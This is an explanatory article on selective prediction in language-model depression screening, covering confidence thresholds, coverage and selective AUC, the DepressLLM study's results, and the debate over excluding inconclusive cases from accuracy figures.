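# Selective prediction in language-model screening for depression: how AUC changes as a confidence threshold leaves more patients unclassified

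## How a language model screens for depression and declines uncertain cases

In selective prediction, a classifier answers some cases and declines the others. In depression screening, the classifier can be a large language model that reads a transcript of a patient speaking and estimates the probability that the patient is depressed. When the estimate is close to 50%, the system gives no answer and a clinician takes the case. Developers set a confidence threshold, the minimum confidence required for an answer. Raising this threshold often improves measured performance on the remaining cases, but it leaves more patients unclassified.

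A screen is a quick test that clinicians give to many people, most of whom do not have the condition, to find those who need a full assessment. It does not establish a diagnosis. Depression is a good candidate for screening because it is common and clinicians often miss it. *The diagnostic accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-2 (PHQ-2)*, the protocol for a large meta-analysis, states that 10% to 20% of patients in medical settings may have major depression.

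### The questionnaire behind the labels

To train or test a screening model, researchers need to know which patients are depressed. Interviewing every patient to make a diagnosis would be expensive, so many studies use a questionnaire, most often the PHQ-9. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams tested it on 6,000 patients in American clinics (*The PHQ-9*, 2001). The PHQ-9 has one question for each of nine symptoms of depression: loss of interest, low mood, poor sleep, tiredness, changed appetite, feeling like a failure, trouble concentrating, unusual slowness or restlessness, and thoughts of death or self-harm. Patients rate how often each symptom has bothered them in the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals range from 0 to 27. A shorter version, the PHQ-8, omits the question about death and self-harm.

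To turn the total into a yes or a no, researchers pick a cutoff and count everyone at or above it as depressed. The customary cutoff is 10, which Kroenke and colleagues treated as the start of moderate depression, with 5 as the start of mild depression. They compared the cutoff of 10 with interviews by mental health professionals and found that 88% of patients with major depression scored 10 or more (the sensitivity), while 88% of patients without it scored below 10 (the specificity). *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* (2025) cites a later meta-analysis that put both figures at 85%.

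Lowering the PHQ-9 cutoff from 10 to 5 catches more people with depression but raises more false alarms. In primary care in Botswana, *The validity and reliability of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening depression* found a sensitivity of 68.6% and a specificity of 79.6% at a cutoff of 10. At a cutoff of 5, sensitivity in the same patients was 93.3% and specificity was 46.7%.

The cutoff also changes the prevalence, which is the share of the screened group that has the condition. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DepressLLM*, collected spoken memories from 3,699 people in South Korea. At a cutoff of 5, 37.9% of them counted as depressed; at 10, only 15.2% did. Prevalence affects how far to trust a positive result. If 100 of 1,000 patients are depressed, a screen with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity flags 85 of those 100 and 135 of the other 900, so only 39% of the patients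 it flags are depressed. If 200 were depressed, the figure would be 59%.

The questionnaire's label only approximates a diagnosis. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (2024) pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants. People with major depression scored 13 on average and those without it scored 4, but the two groups' scores overlapped widely. At least a quarter of the people without major depression scored 6 or more, so a cutoff of 5 would label all of them as depressed. A language model could therefore reproduce every PHQ-9 label and still misclassify many patients.

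### From a transcript to a probability

The simplest way to screen for depression with a language model is to have it fill in the questionnaire for the patient. Teferra, Perivolaris and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging large language models for automated depression screening*, gave seven models 100 interview transcripts and asked for a score on each PHQ-8 question. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, matched the patient's own answer 48.9% of the time on the four-point scale, and 75.9% of the time when the researchers reduced the four grades to two. We can't tell from a score alone how close the model came to giving a different one.

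A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word, a number or a piece of one). Moon and colleagues trained models to predict the PHQ-9 total from a transcript, then used the probability of each number from 0 to 27 instead of only the most likely one. The probability of depression, P, is the sum of the probabilities of all scores at or above the questionnaire cutoff. Suppose that for one transcript the model assigns a probability of 30% to scores of 0–4, 50% to scores of 5–9, and 20% to scores of 10 or more. The patient looks depressed with a cutoff of 5, where P is 0.70, but not with a cutoff of 10, where P is 0.20.

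Moon and colleagues then define confidence by how far P lies from an even chance:

Confidence = 2 × |P − 0.5|

Confidence is 0 when P is 0.5, and 1 when P is 0 or 1. A confidence of 0.95 requires a P of at least 0.975 or at most 0.025. If the confidence reaches a chosen threshold, the system uses the model's label, and the patient is a retained case. Otherwise, the system passes the patient to a person, and the patient is a deferred case. Coverage is the fraction of all patients who are retained. Selective risk is the fraction of retained cases that the model labels wrongly.

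*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to doubt a prediction, ambiguity and novelty. A confidence score of this kind responds only to ambiguity, where the patient's words fit both labels and P tends to land near 0.5. A novel case is unlike anything in the training data, such as an interview in an unfamiliar dialect. P need not be near 0.5 for such a case, so the model may be confidently wrong.

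### Ten invented patients

A small example shows how the figures change when a system declines its least certain cases. Four of these ten patients are depressed according to the questionnaire, and the model labels a patient depressed when P is at least 0.5.

| Patient | Depressed (PHQ-9) | P | Model's label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.95 | depressed | 0.90 |
| B | yes | 0.88 | depressed | 0.76 |
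| C | no | 0.80 | depressed (wrong) | 0.60 |
| D | no | 0.60 | depressed (wrong) | 0.20 |
| E | yes | 0.55 | depressed | 0.10 |
| F | no | 0.42 | not depressed | 0.16 |
| G | yes | 0.25 | not depressed (wrong) | 0.50 |
| H | no | 0.15 | not depressed | 0.70 |
| I | no | 0.10 | not depressed | 0.80 |
| J | no | 0.04 | not depressed | 0.92 |

The usual measure of such a model is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen depressed patient has a higher P than a randomly chosen non-depressed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Four depressed patients and six others make 24 pairs. A and B each outrank all six non-depressed patients, which makes 12 correct pairs. E outranks F, H, I and J, which adds four, and G outranks H, I and J, which adds three. The model therefore orders 19 of the 24 pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.79.

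With the confidence threshold set at 0.4, D, E and F go to a clinician, and coverage falls to 70%. Three depressed and four non-depressed patients remain, which leaves 12 pairs. A and B outrank all four non-depressed patients (eight pairs) and G outranks three of them, so 11 of the 12 pairs are ranked correctly. The selective AUC, or the AUC on retained cases only, is 0.92.

The error rate has hardly changed. The model mislabelled three of the ten patients before and mislabels two of the remaining seven now, so the selective risk is 29%, compared with a full error rate of 30%. Sensitivity has dropped from three in four to two in three, because the deferred patients include E, whom the model had correctly labelled as depressed. The AUC can change much more than the error rate because, as *AUC-based Selective Classification* (Pugnana and Ruggieri, 2022) explains, it is calculated from pairs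 of patients rather than individual patients. Deferring D, E and F removed one of the three wrong labels but four of the five wrongly ordered pairs. These numbers are invented, and others could show a large fall in errors.

### Thresholds and areas with similar names

Papers in this field often use "threshold" or "cutoff" for any of three values without specifying which. The questionnaire cutoff applies to the PHQ-9 score and determines who counts as depressed in the data. The decision threshold applies to P and determines the model's label. It was 0.5 in the table; at 0.2 the model would also correctly flag G but would wrongly flag F. The confidence threshold determines which labels are used, without changing any of them.

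The formula for confidence assumes a decision threshold of 0.5. If a clinic lowered the threshold to 0.2 to miss fewer patients, G's P of 0.25 would be just above it, but G's confidence would still be 0.50.

"AUC" is also ambiguous. On its own, it normally means the area under the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the decision threshold moves. This area equals the share of correctly ordered pairs counted above. The failure-detection AUROC uses the same calculation to measure whether the model is more confident when it is right. It is the chance that a random correct label has higher confidence than a random wrong one. The table has seven correct labels and three wrong ones, which make 21 pairs. The correct label has higher confidence in 15 of them, so the failure-detection AUROC is 0.71.

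The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, works in the other direction: lower is better. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, compute it by ranking cases from most to least confident, taking the selective risk of the top one, the top two and so on down to the full set, and averaging the results. In the table the five most confident labels are all correct. The errors at C, G and D then push the selective risk up, and the average comes to 0.146. Had the same three errors been the three least confident labels, it would have been 0.065. (A variant, the AUGRC, counts undetected errors as a share of all patients.)

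None of these areas measures calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a P of about 0.7, about 70% are depressed. Luo and colleagues argue that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for selective prediction. An extreme case shows why calibration is not sufficient. In the Korean group, with a cutoff of 5, a model that gave every person a P of 0.379 would be perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence would be the same for everyone, so no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

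### Where the idea came from

The reject option is older than machine learning in medicine. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters and looked for the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. His *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimum rule for rejecting and a general relation between errors and rejections. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named the trade-off between risk and coverage, the share of cases classified, and asked which combinations of the two a learning algorithm can guarantee. A user might allow at most 2% errors and want the highest coverage possible within that limit. They also proved that, even with simple linear classifiers, a system can in some cases guarantee zero errors only by rejecting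 everything. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the approach to the kind of network that language models use, and Luo and colleagues now train language models directly to lower the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC).

There is still disagreement about how to judge a screen that declines uncertain cases. One view is that a clinic should use the confident predictions and ignore the rest. Hendrickx and colleagues list the advantages: better performance on the retained cases, more trust from users, and human effort only where the model is unsure. Another view is that a screen's results should cover everyone who took it. A selective AUC of 0.92 excludes Patient E, who is depressed and came to be screened. A third view is that the care that follows matters, rather than either performance figure: how soon a clinician sees E, whether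 that clinician judges her case better than the model did, and whether she gets treatment she would otherwise have missed.

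## The case for using only confident predictions

If a screening model has to label everyone, some of its labels will be close to guesses. When P is 0.52, the label "depressed" is little more reliable than a coin toss, yet on a clinic's list it looks the same as one with a P of 0.99. The argument for selective prediction is that the clinic should act on the label at 0.99 and leave the patient at 0.52 unclassified. That patient is no worse off than without the model, since a clinician would have had to assess her anyway, and the clinic gains some labels it can rely on.

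Using only confident predictions is attractive because models that must rank every patient have done only moderately well with patients' own words. Lho, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide*, tested models on sentences that 1,064 young psychiatric patients in Seoul had completed about themselves and other people. Without task-specific training, three general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google reached AUCs of 0.70 to 0.75 on the sentences about the self. A classifier trained on embeddings of the same text reached 0.84. A clinic that acted on every label from such models would make many mistakes.

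A confidence threshold removes a model's mistakes if they are concentrated among its uncertain predictions. If the mistakes are spread evenly across confidence levels, the threshold only reduces the number of patients who get an answer. Moon and colleagues tested this with DepressLLM, which they trained on spoken memories from 3,699 people in South Korea.

### Training a model to predict a questionnaire score

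The participants came from a research project at two university hospitals, which enrolled both people with psychiatric conditions and healthy volunteers. Each person described a joyful memory and a painful one, spending at least three minutes on each. Interviewers stepped in only when someone had trouble starting or continuing. Two-thirds of the participants were women, 59% were 60 or older, and the average PHQ-9 score was 4.6. Moon and colleagues used 80% of the transcripts for training and set aside 740 people for testing.

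GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, had an AUC of 0.709 when it read both the happy and the painful memories, compared with 0.668 for the painful ones alone and 0.574 for the happy ones alone. But asking everyone for both also made the task hard, because words such as "enjoyable" and "painful" then appeared often in the transcripts of people the model labelled depressed and of people it did not.

GPT-4.1 achieved the AUC of 0.709 without any special training. Moon and colleagues then fine-tuned it, continuing its training on examples that each contained an instruction to predict a PHQ-9 score, a transcript, and the score the person had reported. This raised the AUC to 0.789 at a questionnaire cutoff of 5. The result did not depend much on using OpenAI's model, since a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone can download, reached 0.779.

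Training on scores preserves information that a yes-or-no label loses. With a cutoff of 5, people who score 4 and 5 get opposite labels although they differ by one point, and people who score 5 and 25 get the same label. A clinic with a different cutoff can also use a model trained to predict scores without retraining it.

### One patient, two cutoffs

Moon and colleagues' method, Score-guided Token Probability Summation (SToPS), turns predicted scores into a label and a confidence. Suppose the model is given an invented patient's two memories and assigns the following probabilities to the possible scores.

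| PHQ-9 score | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.02 |
| 5–9 | 0.28 |
| 10–14 | 0.45 |
| 15–27 | 0.25 |

With a cutoff of 5, P is 0.98 and the label is "depressed". The confidence is 2 × |0.98 − 0.5|, or 0.96, which is just above a threshold of 0.95.

The model's most likely score for this patient might be 12, with a probability of only 0.14. But scores of 11, 12 and 13 all lead to the same label, so her classification doesn't depend on which of them is right. Summing the probabilities of the scores on each side of the cutoff leaves only the uncertainty about which side her score is on.

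If the clinic uses a cutoff of 10 instead, P falls to 0.70 and confidence to 0.40, so the clinic would defer her even at a threshold of 0.5. Confidence falls, with the same model and transcript, because she is clearly above the cutoff for mild symptoms but may or may not be above the cutoff for moderate ones.

When a model writes a number one digit at a time, the probability of a score of 12 is the probability of "1" multiplied by the probability of "2" given that "1" came first.

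SToPS also slightly improves the ranking of all patients. DepressLLM had an AUC of 0.789 with SToPS, compared with 0.774 for a version that compared only the probabilities of a yes and a no. (The paper's text gives the gain as 0.050, which does not match its results table.) Moon and colleagues say the larger benefit is a more useful confidence score than they got from the yes-or-no probabilities or from asking the model for its confidence.

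### What happened as the threshold rose

The researchers defined depression as a PHQ-9 score of 5 or more and applied three confidence thresholds to the predictions for the 740 held-out participants. The numbers of people below are calculated from their percentages.

| Confidence threshold | Coverage | People retained | Accuracy | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 740 | 72.8% | 539 |
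| 0.5 | 67.7% | 501 | 80.0% | 401 |
| 0.95 | 11.5% | 85 | 92.9% | 79 |

Subtracting one row from another gives the model's accuracy at each level of confidence. The model was right for 138 of the 239 people with a confidence below 0.5 (58%), 77% of the 416 people between 0.5 and 0.95, and 93% of the remaining 85. These figures are the best argument for deferring patients, because the model's labels for the least certain third were close to worthless and a clinic would lose very little information by discarding them.

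The AUC also rose, from 0.789 for all patients to 0.904 for those retained at a confidence threshold of 0.95. The higher AUC means the model ranked the retained patients more accurately than it ranked the full group, whereas accuracy could have risen simply because the retained patients were further from the decision threshold.

Moon and colleagues repeated the analysis on two datasets that were not used to train the model. VEMOD contains voice recordings by 265 workers at call centres and a public agency, who described their mood and stress three times a day for two weeks. DAIC-WOZ is a public collection of 189 clinical interviews with PHQ-8 scores. At a threshold of 0.95, the selective AUC was 0.872 on VEMOD and 0.995 on DAIC-WOZ.

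An AUC of 0.995 is almost perfect, but the interviews make the task easy, and their AUC was already 0.920 with no threshold. People in these interviews talk directly about their symptoms and treatment, and the phrases DepressLLM identified as important included statements about having no diagnosis of depression, sleeping badly and not being in therapy. When a man says he has never had a diagnosis and sleeps well, the model has little to infer. In the Korean memories, it has to infer how the speaker has felt over the past two weeks from an account of a promotion or a bereavement.

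The interviews are also much longer, averaging about 2,756 tokens against 364 for the memories. But length can't be the main reason for the difference, because the VEMOD transcripts are longer still, at 3,143 tokens, and the model did worse on them. What people talked about seems to matter more. This limits the value of the result for screening, which aims to find people whose depression nobody has noticed yet and who therefore have no diagnosis to mention.

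If coverage at the 0.95 threshold was as low in these groups as in the main test, the two AUCs would be calculated from data on about 30 and 22 people. Coverage may well have been higher for the interviews, where the signals are clearer.

### How much of the gain could be chance

Eighty-five people is a small group from which to calculate an AUC. The Hanley-McNeil formula, a standard approximation, gives the standard error (SE) of an AUC from its value and the number of people on each side:

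SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / mn

Here A is the AUC, m is the number of depressed people and n is the number of non-depressed people. Q₁ is A/(2 − A), which estimates the chance that two random depressed people both outrank one random non-depressed person. Q₂ is 2A²/(1 + A), which estimates the chance that one random depressed person outranks two random non-depressed people. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of A.

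If the test group had the same share of depressed people as the whole dataset, it contained about 280 of them. The table lists 32, 20 and 10 as assumed numbers of depressed people among the 85 retained. At 32 the share is unchanged, while the two lower numbers apply if the threshold removed depressed people more often than others.

| Group | Depressed | Not depressed | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
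| Everyone | 280 | 460 | 0.789 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Retained at 0.95 | 32 | 53 | 0.904 | 0.83–0.98 |
| Retained at 0.95 | 20 | 65 | 0.904 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Retained at 0.95 | 10 | 75 | 0.904 | 0.78–1.00 |

With 20 depressed people, the rise of 0.115 in AUC is about 2.3 times its standard error; with 10, it is only 1.7 times. Both figures treat the two groups as independent, which is a simplification because the 85 are among the 740. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. For a system that leaves nearly nine in ten people unclassified, a true selective AUC of 0.83 would be a modest gain and 0.97 a large one.

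The evidence for a rise in accuracy is stronger. Of the 85 labels, 79 were correct, which gives a 95% interval of about 85% to 97%, well above the 70% to 76% for everyone. Some of the rise may be due to which patients remained. If only 20 of the 85 were depressed, labelling all 85 "not depressed" would be right 76% of the time, compared with 62% in the full group.

These intervals account for chance variation in which patients were in the test set, but not for chance variation in training. Moon and colleagues trained the model three times from different random starting points, or seeds, and the AUC for all patients barely changed. However, they ran the threshold analysis on only one of the three trained models. The confident cases could still differ between runs with similar overall AUCs, because a patient whose P falls from 0.976 to 0.974 is left unclassified at a confidence threshold of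 0.95.

The threshold results also apply only to a PHQ-9 cutoff of 5, which counts people with mild symptoms as depressed. At a cutoff of 10, the model's AUC across all patients was higher, at 0.835, but a clinic using that cutoff can't assume that 11.5% of its patients would clear the threshold or that 92.9% of those patients would be labeled correctly. The invented patient above would have been deferred instead of retained.

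### When the model and the questionnaire disagree

Six of the 85 confident labels were wrong when checked against the PHQ-9. A supporter of selective prediction could argue that the questionnaire may be wrong instead. To investigate this, Moon and colleagues asked two psychiatrists to review 16 confident errors from a variant of DepressLLM that also writes a short explanation of each prediction. In 12 of them, the model had predicted depression in someone who scored below 5, and in the other four it had predicted no depression in someone who scored 5 or more.

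Both psychiatrists agreed with the model in 12 cases, judging the patient depressed in ten and not depressed in two. They disagreed with each other in the remaining four, and they never both agreed with the questionnaire.

In one transcript, a participant who had scored only 2 on the questionnaire spoke of crying when alone and of wanting to die. The psychiatrists rated this person's depression as moderate and severe, and suggested that an attitude of resignation ("Isn't everyone like this?") had led the participant to under-report symptoms. Another participant, who scored 4, described constant pain, worry and a past suicide attempt. Moon and colleagues conclude that confident predictions may sometimes reflect a patient's condition better than the questionnaire does. If so, the 92.9% understates how often the model is right.

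The review supports that conclusion less strongly than the count of 12 out of 16 suggests, partly because it concerns a variant rather than the model in the threshold table. At this level of confidence, the model in the table made six errors, while the variant made at least 16. The variant must have been confident about some 225 people instead of 85 if it was equally accurate, or at most 81% accurate if it was confident about the same number. The two models had almost identical AUCs for all patients (0.786 and 0.789), so their overall performance did not reveal how much they differed among the confident cases.

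The psychiatrists also knew what the model had predicted. They assessed whether its predictions matched their own judgment and commented on its reasoning, keywords and confidence. The paper doesn't describe any ratings they made before seeing this information. A fluent explanation of why someone seems depressed may well persuade a reader who would otherwise have been unsure. Both psychiatrists are co-authors who helped design the study, which is another reason to want a blind review.

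They also did not review any confident predictions that agreed with the questionnaire, and a review of errors alone can only raise the accuracy. If the questionnaire was wrong in three-quarters of the six errors in the main test, the number of correct labels would rise from 79 to 83 or 84. But if psychiatrists would also have rejected one in ten of the 79 labels on which the model and questionnaire agreed, the model would lose about eight correct labels.

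Another difficulty is that the psychiatrists worked from the same words as the model. The PHQ-9 asks about the past two weeks, while the participants described memories that could be decades old. One woman spoke of her son, who had died fifteen years earlier. Her PHQ-9 score was 2, and the model predicted 10. Both psychiatrists judged her depressed, but they noted that anyone would use distressing words about a child's death and that the model had given those words too much weight. In another case, one psychiatrist judged the person normal and thought the model had mistaken past symptoms for current ones, while the other judged the person severely depressed. Perhaps high confidence often means that a transcript contains a great deal of suffering, which is related to current depression but not the same.

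The psychiatrists' comments raise doubts about the model's confidence, which this method depends on. In four of the ten cases where they agreed that the person was depressed, they thought the model should have been less certain, usually because the transcript contained little about the person's current mood. Five of the 16 errors had a confidence of 1.0, so no confidence threshold would have sent those five people to a clinician.

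*Deep learning for detecting depression in individuals with and without alexithymia* (Lam, Xian and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that self-report can fail. The Hong Kong study concerns alexithymia, a difficulty in recognising and describing one's own emotions that affects about one person in ten. A psychiatrist interviewed 299 people with the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, in which the clinician rates the symptoms, and 113 of them counted as currently depressed. Participants also rated themselves on the seven-question depression part of the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale.

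Measured against the psychiatrist's ratings, the self-report form had an AUC of 0.79 across the whole group but 0.35 among the 50 people with alexithymia. A value below 0.5 means that people the psychiatrist considered depressed tended to rate themselves as less depressed than the others did. Eight small language models trained on transcripts of the interviews had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.96 in the same 50 people.

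Only 15 of the 50 people were not depressed, so the Hanley-McNeil interval around the AUC of 0.35 runs from about 0.18 to 0.52. Because the interval includes 0.5, the form may have been uninformative in this group rather than ranking people backwards, although it clearly did worse than among people without alexithymia. The form put 39 of the 50 in the depressed range, compared with the psychiatrist's 35, so its poor performance wasn't simply a failure to flag depression.

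This supports the suggestion by Moon and colleagues that limited emotional awareness explains some of the disagreements between their model and the PHQ-9. But the result may not carry over, for two reasons. The self-report form used in Hong Kong mainly covers thoughts and feelings, whereas the PHQ-9 also covers sleep, appetite and tiredness, which people may be able to report even if they struggle to name emotions. The Hong Kong models also had a great advantage, because they were given the same interviews the psychiatrist had used to produce the ratings. Lam and colleagues acknowledge this and propose testing on ordinary conversation, with a separate clinical assessment.

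The two projects also used different training labels, which were a clinician's ratings for the Hong Kong models and participants' own PHQ-9 scores for DepressLLM. If people with alexithymia fill in the PHQ-9 inaccurately, DepressLLM learned from their mistaken scores. It could still be more accurate than the questionnaire for a particular person, because it learned from thousands of people, most of whom may have reported accurately. Testing this would require clinical interviews, and none of the 740 labels came from one.

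### Speech recordings and hospital records

The idea of a depression screen that abstains predates DepressLLM. In *Automated Speech Analysis for Risk Detection of Depression, Anxiety, Insomnia, and Fatigue*, Riad, Denais and colleagues (2024) argued that such systems should be able to withhold an answer and leave uncertain cases to health staff. They asked 865 French adults to describe, in smartphone recordings, how they felt and how they had been sleeping. Their system uses part of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, to convert the sound into numbers, from which a simple classifier estimates the probability of depression. The classifier's confidence is the probability of the more likely label.

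On 131 held-out participants, the AUC was 0.78 for depression as measured by the Beck Depression Inventory, a 21-question form. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where zero is perfect, was 0.28, which Riad and colleagues describe as their best result for selective prediction. If risk here means the error rate, as it usually does, this is a small improvement over a program that labels everyone "not depressed" with the same confidence. Because 42 of the 131 participants were above the cutoff, that program would be wrong 32% of the time at any coverage, and its AURC would be about 0.32.

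The comparison is worse for the PHQ-9. Only 19 of the 131 scored 10 or more, so the same program would have an area of about 0.15. If 0.28 was the real system's best result, its area was at least that large. A program that never finds anyone depressed is useless as a screen, and its error rate makes it look better than it is. Even so, these figures offer little support for the idea that the system abstained in the right cases.

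Riad and colleagues also checked whether the system worked equally well for different groups of people, using the F1-score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged people who are truly above the cutoff. For depression on the Beck inventory, the score in the worst-served age group was a quarter of the score for everyone. On the PHQ-9 it was zero, so in at least one age group the system correctly flagged nobody. The researchers suggest that abstention could make up for such differences. That would require the system to be less confident about the people it serves badly, which they did not test.

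The most convincing gains come from work on hospital records, where a person can check the answer. In *Selective prediction for extracting unstructured clinical data*, Swaminathan, Lopez and colleagues wanted to extract facts from pathology reports at Stanford Hospital, such as whether a patient had glioblastoma, a brain cancer. Researchers usually pay people called abstractors to read such reports one by one. The team trained a simple statistical model on the words in the reports and set two probability thresholds. The model labelled reports below the lower threshold negative and those above the upper threshold positive, leaving the rest for abstractors to read.

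To judge how bad each kind of mistake was and set the thresholds accordingly, Swaminathan and colleagues asked clinicians and abstractors how many reports they would be willing to read by hand to avoid one. After the team dropped one outlier, the six remaining answers averaged 13.5 reports to avoid a false positive and 8 to avoid a false negative.

If the model is well calibrated, these costs determine the probability threshold for each label. Labelling a report positive when its probability is p has an expected cost of 13.5 × (1 − p), which is lower than the cost of reading one report only when p is above 0.926. Labelling it negative has an expected cost of 8 × p, which is lower only when p is below 0.125. The team instead searched possible pairs of thresholds and chose the one with the lowest total cost. These thresholds require different levels of certainty for the two labels, whereas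 the confidence formula in DepressLLM, at a threshold of 0.95, requires the same certainty for both. This is a limitation because a clinic more worried about missing a depressed patient than about raising a false alarm would want stricter evidence before calling someone healthy.

For glioblastoma, the model left 43% of reports for the abstractors to label. Among the reports it labelled, specificity was 0.96, compared with 0.79 for a model that labelled every report, and sensitivity was 0.96 compared with 0.94. When the task was to identify one type of operation for rectal cancer, the model left only 10% of reports unlabelled, and sensitivity rose from 0.71 to 0.91. The total cost of mistakes and manual reading fell by 41% on that task. This is a much better trade-off than DepressLLM's, which reaches 92.9% accuracy only when 88.5% of patients are deferred.

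Part of the difference is that a pathology report usually contains the answer, so an abstractor can settle difficult cases by reading the reports, and every patient gets a label. At a threshold of 0.95, DepressLLM left 655 of 740 people unclassified. A clinician might not be able to tell which of them were depressed from the two memories each person gave, and would have to interview them to find out.

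## The case for counting every patient

DepressLLM had an AUC of 0.789 across 740 people, and 0.904 across the 85 who were still classified when the confidence threshold was raised to 0.95. Raising the threshold did not change the model's prediction (P) for anyone. The AUC rose because it no longer included the other 655 people. Those who want to judge a screen by all its patients say that the 85 were easier to classify, so the higher AUC does not show that the screen works better.

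The problem is worst when a clinic has to choose between models. Fine-tuning raised the AUC on the same 740 people, so it did make the model better at the task. But if another model had an AUC of 0.85 for all 740, DepressLLM's 0.904 would not help the clinic choose between them. The 0.904 covers only the 85 patients DepressLLM was most confident about, and the other model might reach 0.95 on its own most confident 85. Yet the abstract by Moon and colleagues reports the rise to 0.904 without mentioning that it leaves out 88.5% of the patients.

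### Inconclusive results in medicine

Many medical tests sometimes give unclear results. *Diagnostic accuracy studies* (Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) divides these into invalid and valid results. A urine sample contaminated with skin bacteria gives an invalid result, and the laboratory can ask for another sample. A blood marker that falls between the healthy and diseased ranges gives a valid but inconclusive result, and repeating the test would usually produce the same one. DepressLLM's deferred cases are valid but inconclusive, since the model has processed the transcript and calculated a P. At a confidence threshold of 0.95, even a patient with a P of 0.97 counts as inconclusive.

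Researchers often drop valid inconclusive results before they calculate accuracy. Shinkins and colleagues say this is rarely justified. Their example is a type of CT scan used to look for bladder cancer.

| Scan result | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 130 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 101 |
| Negative | 8 | 497 |

Without the middle row, the scan looks almost perfect. Sensitivity is 94%, specificity rounds to 100%, and 99% of the patients with a positive scan have cancer. But doctors would examine the bladders of the 111 people in the middle row with a camera, as they would after a positive scan. If the inconclusive results therefore count as positive, sensitivity hardly changes, but specificity falls to 83%, and only 58% of the people sent for the examination have cancer. Those sent for this invasive procedure would include 101 healthy people whose scans were inconclusive.

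By the same reasoning, DepressLLM has low specificity at its highest threshold, 0.95. If every deferred patient sees a clinician, deferral has the same consequence as a positive result. The test group contained about 460 people who were not depressed, assuming it had the same prevalence as the full dataset. The model gave 79 correct labels at this threshold, so it correctly cleared at most 79 of those 460 people, a specificity of no more than about 17%. Sensitivity would be about 98% or higher, but only because the clinic would interview nearly everybody.

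STARD 2015, a checklist medical journals use for studies of diagnostic tests, asks researchers to report how they handled indeterminate results. *15. Indeterminate results*, from the EQUATOR Network, explains why. Ignoring these results can bias the accuracy estimate unless they occur at random, and their frequency usually limits how useful a test can be. The explanation cites frequencies of up to 40%. DepressLLM leaves 32% of patients unclassified at a confidence threshold of 0.5 and 88.5% at 0.95.

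Studies often fail to report inconclusive and missing results explicitly. Shinkins and colleagues collected 22 reviews covering 1,156 studies and found that only 35% of the studies did so. *Transparency and completeness of reporting of depression screening tool accuracy studies* found a similar weakness in depression research, where 76% of the studies it reviewed did not adequately explain how they handled missing data.

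### Why the remaining patients are easier

A test's measured performance depends on who takes it. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, show this with a simulated disease. A person has the disease if some quantity, such as blood sugar, is above a cutoff, and the test measures that quantity with a small error. The error rarely changes the result for someone far from the cutoff, but it can easily misclassify someone close to it.

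In one simulated population, 20% of people had the disease, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In another with the same prevalence but fewer people near the cutoff, sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 99%. A reader who compared only prevalence would miss this difference.

Usher-Smith and colleagues also describe a doctor considering a test for bacterial infection. One study, which compared patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, found 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. If 10% of the doctor's own patients are infected, 78% of positive results would be correct at those rates. A study of the general population found 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity, at which only half of the positive results would be correct. If the doctor trusted the first study, they could prescribe many unnecessary antibiotics.

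Dropping uncertain patients after the test produces a similar gap. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that this can leave "an unrepresentative spectrum of extremes". In depression screening, the remaining patients would tend to be those who sound very well or very unwell, while many of the patients a clinic would like help with are in between.

A confidence threshold also selects patients differently from a study that recruits only clear cases. It removes patients for whom the model's confidence is low, and these may not be the patients with PHQ-9 scores near the cutoff. A second model would have low confidence for different patients, so two models could each retain 11.5% of the same 740 patients with hardly any overlap. Their selective AUCs might then measure performance on different groups, even at equal coverage.

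### When leaving patients out does no harm

Statisticians disagree about whether exclusion inflates accuracy. Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, point out that excluding people with unusable results can give unbiased estimates of sensitivity, specificity and AUC. This requires that, among people with the disease, those with unusable results would have tested positive as often as the others, and that the same holds among people without it. A dropped urine sample meets this condition. Unusable results can even be more common among healthy people than sick people without biasing these three estimates, though the estimated share of positive results that are correct would then be biased.

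Ma and colleagues also show bias in the stricter "intention to diagnose" approach, which counts an unusable result as a missed case if the person has the disease and as a false alarm if not. In simulations where 10% of results were missing at random, this approach underestimated sensitivity by 12.6% and specificity by 11.9%. In real data from 26 studies of CT scans of the heart's arteries, the AUC was 0.99 with the unusable scans left out and 0.93 with all of them counted as errors.

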